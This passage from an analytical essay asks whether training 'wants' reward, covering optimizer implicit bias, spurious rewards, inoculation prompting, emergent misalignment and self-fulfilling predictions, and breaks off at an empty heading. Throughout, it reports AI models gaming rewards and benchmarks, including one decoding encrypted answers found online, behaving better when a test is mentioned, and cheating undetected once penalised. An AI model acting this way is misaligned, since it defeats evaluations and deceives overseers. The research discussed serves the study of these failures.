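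Newer results vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found rates of reward hacking from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The attempts also took different forms, and some models tampered with a task's constraints when it was hard. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. He also describes a test by the software company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working it out.

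In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and gives a rate of 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the lowest rate was 0.8 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs.

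Low cheating rates like Astra's don't refute the prediction. If a developer removes loopholes from the training tasks or penalises the model for using them, that changes which behaviour scores best, and we should expect less cheating. But outsiders rarely know what the developer rewarded, so when they explain a high or low rate by what training must have rewarded, they are choosing the goal after seeing the result.

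The rate of cheating also depends on whether the prompt mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious loophole, and it cheated 34 per cent of the time. When the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same change lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author spent only a couple of days on this and calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a low rate on a recognisable test may not carry over to ordinary work.

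Amodei and his co-authors predicted that loopholes would become more common as complexity increased, but the evidence is mixed. In Rogero's survey, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less. The trend toward more elaborate cheating is clearer. In CoastRunners, the agent only had to drive a boat in circles, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them.

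Language models also start with more relevant knowledge than the boat, which had to find the lagoon by trial and error. Before its first reward, a language model has already trained on a great deal of text about programs, tests and ways to game them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the gridworlds of 2017, found that without any training on the task, leading models got a high visible reward while doing badly on the hidden measure. Such a loophole starts near the top row of the table above. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures, as we should expect if only the visible reward enters the updates.

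### Penalties for cheating

A developer who finds a loophole may be tempted to penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. If we treat training as wanting to avoid the penalty, it can do so by producing either a model that doesn't cheat or one that the monitor doesn't catch. METR warned in 2025 that penalties could have the second result and cited experiments in which they did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a penalty that reduced open talk of shortcuts, but doesn't show that the model took fewer of them.

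The attribution is useful here because it draws attention to the second route, hidden cheating, which a developer who thinks of the penalty as a message to the model could easily overlook. It doesn't predict which route training will take. Hidden cheating earns more reward than honest work if it passes more tests and both avoid the penalty, but it may also be much rarer at the start of training. METR suggests repairing the scoring function when a monitor detects cheating, instead of punishing the model. The loophole then stops earning reward, even if the monitor would miss it next time.

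### Looking for loopholes before the run

The forecast that a reward has a loophole is weak because it is nearly always true. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that if a model can mix its behaviours in any proportions, two different rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. Rewards that express the same preferences in different units count as the same.

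Even a reward that ranks each individual behaviour correctly can fail this test. Suppose that behaviours A, B and C have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, while the written reward gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. A model that does A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise scores 0.6 on both measures. If it switches to always doing B, the written reward rises to 0.9 and the true value falls to 0.5. But A is still best on both measures, so training may pass through B without ending there. The theorem guarantees that a bad change exists, but it doesn't show that training will make that change or that the change will last.

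To make a useful forecast, an engineer has to identify the specific loophole, and the intentional stance helps her do this without a training run. She can read the reward and ask how someone who cared about nothing else would get a high score. Amodei and his co-authors list several places to look. The reward may depend on what a sensor can detect, on a learned model with blind spots, on a measure that usually but not always accompanies success, or on a computer that the model being trained can tamper with. She can then close any loopholes she finds. In CoastRunners, for example, she could award points for each target only once.

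"Training approximately maximizes the reward" has the same logical content as the intentional version, and someone could use it to search for high-scoring behaviours. If the intentional version does better, it is because people have a lifetime of practice at imagining how a student or a salesman might get round a rule. Gardner similarly said that people find some logical problems easier when they are about agents. This advantage is real but limited to loopholes that a person might think of, which exclude goblins but include closing one's eyes, deleting the answer file and perhaps circling in a lagoon.

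The search produces a list of candidate loopholes, but it doesn't show which ones training will reinforce, when, or whether the model will ever try them. To find out, the engineer can look at what the model does before training, as Ben did in the invented example. Suppose she draws 3,000 responses and none uses a certain loophole. If the loophole's probability were 0.001 or more, she would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so its probability is probably below 0.001. With the rewards in the two-behaviour example, a loophole that rare would need more than 844 units of time to reach a probability of 0.5. She can compare this time with the planned length of the run to decide which loopholes to close first.

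Her estimate can go out of date during the run, because a network's behaviours share parameters. A model that learns to open files to understand a programming problem also becomes more likely to open the file with the expected answers, even if it has never earned reward for doing so. She would have to keep sampling responses as training goes on and checking them for the same loopholes.

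## Which model training finds when the loss leaves it open

A loophole forecast depends on one behaviour scoring better than another. But a large network usually has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so many parameter settings reach the same lowest loss, and the resulting models can give different answers to inputs that weren't in the data. The end-state reading doesn't predict which of these models training will produce.

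### Three models with zero loss

Two parameters and one training example are enough to show this. Let the model's output be θ₁ times the first input plus θ₂ times the second, and suppose that for the input (1, 2) the right output is 5. The loss is

L = ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5)²

It is zero whenever θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, which is true of every point on a straight line.

The gradient is (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so gradient descent always changes θ₂ by twice as much as θ₁. From (0, 0), the gradient is (−5, −10), and one update with a step size of 0.2 moves the parameters to (1, 2), where the loss is zero and they stop changing. From (3, 0), the gradient is (−2, −4), and one update moves them to (3.4, 0.8). Another optimizer might use only the sign of each component of the gradient and change both parameters by the same amount. From (0, 0), with steps that shrink as the loss approaches zero, it ends at about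 (1.67, 1.67).

| Training run | Final parameters | Loss | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Descent by signs from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 1.67 |

Someone who reasons that training wants lower loss will correctly forecast a loss of zero in all three runs, but has no reason to forecast an output of 1 for the new input rather than 3.4. They could forecast the output from the update rule. Gradient descent can move only along the direction (1, 2), at right angles to the line of solutions, so it ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that the same is true of larger problems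 of this kind. Researchers call a tendency to end at some solutions rather than others "implicit bias" when it comes from the training procedure and not from the loss formula.

### The widest margin

Soudry and colleagues proved a stronger result for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a parameter and choose between two classes by the sign of the sum. If the parameters classify every training example correctly, doubling them all makes the classifier more confident and lowers the usual classification loss. During training, the parameters therefore keep growing and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Only the parameters' direction affects which class the model chooses, and many directions would take the loss towards zero. The theorem states that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest training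 example.

This happens because an example's influence on the gradient falls exponentially as the model gets it right more confidently. An example with a score of 10 has about 1/150 as much influence as one with a score of 5. Eventually, the examples nearest the dividing line determine the direction almost alone.

The input (1, 2) is now the only training example, and it belongs to the positive class. Gradient descent keeps adding multiples of (1, 2) to the parameters, so they approach that direction. This happens whether they start at (0, 0) or (3, 0), because the starting values become negligible as the parameters grow. Descent by signs approaches the direction (1, 1) instead. Both classifiers get the example right with a loss that approaches zero, but they classify the input (3, −2) differently. The first gives it a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and the second a score of 3 − 2 = 1.

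Training approaches the maximum margin very slowly. Halving the loss takes about twice as many updates, but halving the remaining gap in direction means squaring the number of updates, for example from a thousand to a million. A model can therefore keep changing long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between the 50th pass and the last, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. Its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger parameters made it more confident about the images it still got wrong. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is trained under certain conditions.

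The optimizer Adam behaves like both methods in turn. It adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, to the running measure by which it divides each gradient. While the gradients are much larger than this constant, Adam moves every parameter by a similar amount, much like descent by signs. Once they are much smaller, its updates become proportional to the gradient. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long each phase lasts. If the step size shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, the time until the updates become proportional to the gradient grows only with the square of the logarithm of one over the constant, while the classifier takes far longer to change direction, a time that grows as a power of one over the constant. In the example with one input, the parameters would first approach the direction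 (1, 1) and only much later turn towards (1, 2). Depending on the data, such a turn can make a model better or worse on new inputs.

Fan and Szepesvári assume that every update uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that on some datasets, Adam approaches the same classifier as gradient descent if each update uses a single example. An engineer who says that Adam "wants" a certain kind of margin would therefore have to specify the batch size and how far training has progressed.

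### The effect of step size

A long step can also lead to a different solution from many short ones, because it leaves the smooth path that infinitely small steps would trace. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found a modified loss whose smooth path lies closer to the real updates:

modified loss = loss + (step size / 4) × (length of the gradient)²

The second term is large where the loss is steep, so gradient descent on the ordinary loss behaves roughly as if somebody had added a penalty for steepness. Longer steps make the penalty larger. From this, Barrett and Dherin predicted that longer steps would lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and to models that are more accurate on new data. Their experiments with image classifiers confirmed both predictions. The approximation holds only for moderate step sizes.

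The penalty doesn't affect where the regression example ends, because every point on the line of solutions is equally flat. Barrett and Dherin use a different model, which multiplies its input by two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the right output for the input 1 is 1, the loss ½(*ab* − 1)² is zero wherever *ab* = 1. Starting from *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, training ends at about (2.06, 0.49) with very small steps and about (1.83, 0.55) with a step size of 0.4. The larger steps end at a flatter point, where the curvature in the steepest direction is 3.65 instead of 4.47.

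We can check why by multiplying out the update. Each one multiplies *a*² − *b*² by

1 − (step size × (*ab* − 1))²

With very small steps, this factor is so close to 1 that *a*² − *b*² hardly changes over the whole run. With longer steps, it is noticeably below 1, which brings *a* and *b* closer together in size. Both final models give the same output for every input because the output depends only on the product of *a* and *b*, but in a large network, models at flat and steep minima can give different outputs.

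Barrett and Dherin also trained with short steps and added the penalty on steepness to the loss, to rule out the possibility that longer steps had improved accuracy for some unrelated reason. Accuracy rose again. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends their calculation to Adam.

### Rewards that carry no information

In reinforcement learning, developers can give every possible model the same expected reward by assigning rewards at random. If each response earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss, the expected reward is always 0.5, and the view that "training wants reward" gives no reason to expect a lasting change in any direction.

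Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They trained it on mathematical problems with five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4 per cent.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
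| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers produced a larger gain than the coin toss, although someone who expected training to pursue reward would have predicted that the model would give more wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still mostly rewarded sound reasoning.

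Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little from the same uninformative rewards or got worse. The difference probably lies in what the models did before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, though it had no way to run the code. It was right in 61 per cent of those solutions and in only 28 per cent of the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to about 96 per cent. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 per cent, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Before the training with random rewards, forcing the model to begin by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent. The same opening reduced Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

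Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under random rewards to the clipping rule in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards should push every behaviour up as often as down. But the clipping rule ignores further pushes on a word's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion. They calculated that the remaining pushes don't cancel out, and argued that these favour whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, the steady rise disappeared, and accuracy went up or down by chance. Their first version, in June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work, but by February 2026 they were presenting the clipping rule as the explanation.

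Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two rival accounts. One is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers. The other account is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models of any family can improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

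All of these explanations attribute the outcome to the starting model or the update rule, since the reward is the same in every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds the input as another factor. In its experiments, an OLMo model received random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of text. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though there was no problem to solve.

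### Correct answers that increased cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested whether reinforcing only honest solutions keeps a model from exploiting loopholes. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. When prompted to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then discarded every cheating response and trained the model to reproduce the 146 honest ones that remained, but with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompts.

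The trained model cheated more than before on new problems of the same type. When the encouragement stayed in the training prompts, the same procedure made the model cheat less. The increase probably came from the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In half of the honest responses, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them. In one, it considered working around the wrong test and then decided to write a correct program. Training on these responses without the encouragement in the prompt made the model more likely to reason this way when given an ordinary request.

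"Training wants honest programs" fails to predict this result because it substitutes the developers' purpose for the loss, which measured how well the model reproduced whole responses, including the reasoning. "Training wants lower loss" fits the result, but it would also have fitted a fall in cheating. Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, had long argued that reward reinforces the computations that led to it instead of giving the model a goal. He says this view predicted the research's success, though he admits the prediction wasn't precise. One reader replied that training favours the easiest way to produce the same words, which need not be the computation that first produced them.

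The effect also depends on the starting model. GPT-4.1 often cheated before the training, and the same training made it cheat less, though still more than it would have if the prompts had stayed the same. Azarbal and colleagues studied only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

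### The same answers with a different instruction

The reverse change to a prompt can reduce cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by printing the expected value. In one version, each prompt also said the code should work only on the provided test and fail on everything else. When tested without this instruction, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

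Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, show the effect with two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, it learned both habits and applied them to other topics. When the training prompts included a statement that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but afterwards answered in English. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. To check this, they first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked only once the model had learned it.

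A model that always responds in Spanish and one that does so only when instructed can fit the inoculated data equally well, because every prompt in that data includes the instruction to use Spanish.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's later behaviour can differ from its training data by much more than a choice of language. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such behaviour at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. Other training data can also cause misalignment. *Activation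 Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent would fit the training data as well as one that is malicious about everything. Betley and colleagues showed that a small change to the data can change which of the two training produces. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The resulting models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

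Tan and colleagues got a similar result by stating in the training prompts that the model is a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow habit in each. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art and music.

Anthropic found the same kind of effect in reinforcement learning with real loopholes. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in November 2025 that models could become broadly misaligned after learning to exploit loopholes in the company's training environments. An instruction that presented the exploits as acceptable substantially reduced this misalignment. The instruction doesn't change how the tests score a program, so a forecast based only on the reward would be the same with or without it.

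However, changing the instruction may only restrict the misalignment to certain contexts. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code with legitimate requests, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time if the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. Mixing in harmless data had a comparable effect. A GPT-4o model trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 per cent of the time when prompted to answer as a Python string.

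The results can even depend on the length of the training responses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. Most of this apparent effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

### Adding further wants

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that training wants more than lower loss, perhaps also simplicity, small parameters, or flat minima. When two actions serve one of a person's desires equally well, another desire decides between them, and training might choose between models with equal loss in the same way. Optimizers do have lasting tendencies of this kind, so the reply is worth testing.

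In the regression example, suppose an engineer has seen only the run from (0, 0) and says that training wants zero loss and, among solutions with zero loss, the smallest parameters. Her description makes a prediction for any other run. For the run from (3, 0), it predicts (1, 2) again, and so an output of 1 for the new input, but the actual output is 3.4. She could instead say that training wants to stay close to where it began, which fits both runs of gradient descent and is correct for every other starting point. This fails for descent by signs, which ends as close as possible to the start only if we measure distance by the parameter that moved furthest. Each correction came from looking at the update rule or at the result.

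Once she has found the right extra want to attribute to training, it can still save her work. "The nearest solution to the start" is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and it lets her predict where any run of gradient descent on this problem will end without calculating the updates. The maximum margin is equally useful, since she can calculate it separately without any training. But she learned where these summaries apply from proofs about the optimizer, and "training approximately minimizes the loss and ends near its starting point" would give the same forecasts without mentioning wants.

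In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a test for such additions. They treat the finished model as if it minimized the loss plus an unknown penalty, and estimate how strong the penalty would have to be to balance the remaining slope of the loss. Then they remove the suspected source of the penalty, such as early stopping, add the estimated penalty to the loss, and train again. If the estimate is good, the new run should end at the original parameters. The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added themselves and reproduced a known effect of early stopping.

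This is a much stricter test than attributing a want to training after seeing the finished model, because the second run can produce a different model. Rudoler and colleagues say that even a match shows only that the two procedures are equivalent on the training set, not that the penalty affected the first one. Barrett and Dherin's extra term passed a similar test when they added it to the loss. In both cases, the researchers had to specify the penalty as a formula, which "training wants simplicity" doesn't provide.

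The language model experiments are harder to explain by attributing another want to training. For random rewards, one could say that training wants the model to do more of what it already does. But Shao and colleagues reached this idea by analysing the clipping rule, and from that analysis they also knew to test it by switching clipping off. Nobody would have thought of that test by assuming that training wants reward or familiarity.

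Simplicity is the obvious candidate for what training favors in emergent misalignment, because being malicious everywhere might be simpler than being malicious only about code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues which argues that training produces the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer to reach than the narrow one. If "simple" just means easy for the optimizer, someone has to measure which solution is easier before calling it simple, and saying that training wants the simple solution only restates that measurement. To predict the outcome, an engineer would need a measure she can apply before the run, such as how far the parameters must move to reach each solution. That measure would also have to give a different result when the same insecure programs follow a teacher's request.

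## Loss reductions that training does not pursue

Training can move away from a model with a lower loss even when nothing prevents training from reaching it. This happens when a prediction changes what it predicts. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money because of the forecast, and the forecast then looks accurate. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction "that somehow brings about its own truth". A model whose predictions have such effects can reach a lower loss by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. On the any-means reading, training lowers the loss by every available route, so it should do both.

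In October 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a short story about a forecasting machine called Predict-O-Matic, whose makers disagree about what it will do. An intern argues that several forecasts might come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician points out that the machine's updates only move its forecasts closer to what it has already observed, so the forecasts might cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. Demski did not fully endorse any of the characters' views. A one-parameter model is enough to show what they disagree about.

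### A forecast that calms the market

Suppose a model publishes a daily forecast of how far a currency will rise, and traders react to it. The forecast is the model's only parameter, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The currency's average movement is 0 whatever the forecast, but a higher forecast calms the traders, so the variance of the movement is 1 − θ. The expected squared error is then

expected loss = θ² + (1 − θ)

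The first term is the loss from forecasting θ when the average is 0, and the second is the random movement that no one can forecast. The total is lowest, at 0.75, when θ = 0.5. The accurate forecast, 0, has a loss of 1.

Gradient descent treats past movements as fixed. On fixed data, only the first term depends on θ, so the average gradient is 2θ and every update pushes the forecast towards 0. Suppose training starts at the best value, 0.5, with a step size of 0.1. The first update moves θ to 0.4, which lowers the expected loss on the movements already collected from 0.75 to 0.66. But the traders then see the lower forecast, the variance rises to 0.6, and the loss on the next batch is 0.76. Each later update also lowers the loss on the data already collected, but the loss on new data keeps rising, to 0.78 after the second update and then towards 1.

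Other procedures find the lower loss. Someone could publish forecasts of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a few months each and compare the losses, which would be about 1, 0.81, 0.75, 0.81 and 1. They would then keep 0.5. REINFORCE would also end close to 0.5 if each published forecast counted as a response and its reward were minus the squared error, because it would sample forecasts slightly above and below the current one, and their rewards would include the traders' reaction. Even gradient descent would reach 0.5 if a developer who knew how traders react put the term 1 − θ into the loss before calculating the slope, which would then be 2θ − 1.

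The model, the traders and the way of scoring a forecast are the same in all these cases, but the procedures differ in whether the forecast's effect on the traders feeds into the update.

### Forecasts that come true

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues distinguish the forecast with the best expected score, counting its own effects, from one that is accurate after people react to it. In the currency example, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate in this sense, even with scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence.

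One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it gives the run a probability of *p*, the true probability becomes

*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate. The intern in Demski's story would ask how the machine chooses between them. If training makes small updates that treat outcomes as given, the result depends on the starting forecast, not on which forecast gives the lowest loss. At a forecast of 50 per cent, the true probability is 47.6 per cent, so training lowers the forecast and keeps lowering it until it reaches 10 per cent. At 70 per cent, the true probability is 71.8 per cent, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 90 per cent.

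The expected squared error is 0.09 at both of these end points. A predictor that minimized the error by any means would instead forecast a bank run with 100 per cent probability, which would raise the true probability to 94.6 per cent and lower the error to 0.054. Someone who assumed that training minimizes the error by any means would therefore expect a forecast that nearly always ruins the bank, but training that began at 50 per cent would end with a forecast under which the bank usually survives.

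Oesterheld and colleagues also asked whether a better scoring rule could make the best-scoring forecast accurate. With two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a scoring rule can bring that forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, but only by penalizing the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general. Under suitable conditions, holding outcomes fixed during each update leads to accurate forecasts without changing the scoring rule.

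Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Training raises a prediction below the threshold, because most of these patients then die, and lowers a prediction above it, because most then survive, so gradient descent moves the prediction back and forth across 70 per cent. With small steps and squared error, the patients would go without the extra care about five sevenths of the time, and about 70 per cent of them would die. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70 per cent, which never triggers the extra care, so 90 per cent would die. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a prediction just above the threshold.

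Updates that treat outcomes as given can still make people more predictable. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a prediction machine would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because it would need to know its forecast before making it. In the comments, Demski described someone who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next forecasts work better as suggestions. Neither the person nor the learning algorithm searches for a self-fulfilling forecast, but together they drift towards one. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that training pursues influence over people, since the loss would fall here too.

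### Which parameters get the credit

The currency model has only one parameter, and its forecast affects only the outcome it is scored on. In a large network, an answer to one question might make a later question easier. Demski considered this case in *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose the helpful answer scores slightly worse on the first question but leads to a large gain on the second. The update for the first question reflects only the lower score, so it makes that answer less likely. The update for the second question strengthens whatever produced a good answer there, which may not include the parameters that made the question easy.

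The manipulation could survive if the same parameters happened to produce both answers. Demski thought this would be fragile, because other parts of the network could learn to give the easy second answer without contributing to the high-loss first one. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, which explicitly tracks how an action affects later rewards. He called his argument a rough intuition and asked whether anyone could formalize it. Experiments the following year tested the same idea in much simpler systems.

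### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can change the distribution of their own future data. It defines an incentive for a behaviour as "present" if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

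In these terms, the loss function and the environment determine which incentives are present, but not which ones a training process reveals. In most experiments, it is hard to tell which incentives were revealed, because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if its network is too small, if its training is too short, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

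In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 2 per step. One that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an expected error of about 1.25, because the false prediction adds about 0.25 and fixing the first number at 0 removes 1. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting 0 even though this gives a higher error.

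The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The developers set the algorithm to maximize only the immediate reward, so it passes the test by defecting.

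Ordinary gradient descent passed the supervised test, and REINFORCE passed the prisoner's dilemma test. Neither took an improvement that was available at every step and required only a single change of behaviour. The supervised result contradicts the any-means reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defender of that reading could say that training wanted only the immediate reward, since the developers had deliberately excluded future rewards, but this defence is harder to maintain when other algorithms are compared.

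### Population-based training

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their parameters, and then randomly varies settings such as the step size. Krueger and colleagues added this outer procedure to the learners that had passed and ranked them only by performance at the last step of each interval. The formula for the loss or reward stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. They failed more often with short intervals, which give the outer procedure more chances to copy learners.

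This happens because copying acts on whole learners after their behaviour has had its effects. By the time learners are ranked, one that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −0.5. Copying therefore spreads cooperation, even though the gradient inside each learner still favours defection.

A long time horizon can't be the whole explanation, since failures also occurred when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating learners. If one switches to defection, it scores 0.5 and a second learner becomes a copy of it. At the next step, the second defector scores 0.5 but the original one drops to −0.5. Under the same rules, both defectors would score −0.5 one step later, while the three cooperators would still score 0. Copies of cooperators would then gradually replace the defectors. So a learner that cooperates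 now tends to score well because it probably also cooperated at the previous step, even though cooperating now lowers its immediate reward.

To separate these two explanations, the researchers tested algorithms with only one of the features. They first replaced the copying with an outer version of REINFORCE that increased the total reward over an interval. This algorithm produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if the longer horizon were responsible.

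Q-learning with no outer procedure and no weight on future rewards cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the first five runs. If each previous move were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the algorithm should learn to defect. But it usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for cooperation comes mostly from rewards of 0 and its estimate for defection mostly from rewards of −0.5. The two estimates can stay almost equal, and cooperation then persists.

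This failure occurred in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, which is less often than three in five. It also required a start in which the previous move was cooperation and the algorithm already had an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues did not prove that they would last forever.

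The Q-learning result is a problem for the explanation that the passing learners passed because training wanted only immediate reward. This version of Q-learning is also set up to increase only immediate reward, yet it sometimes settles on the move that always earns less of it. Explaining the result by false value estimates works better, but we can only tell which estimates will be false if we know how the algorithm averages its experience.

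### Swapping environments

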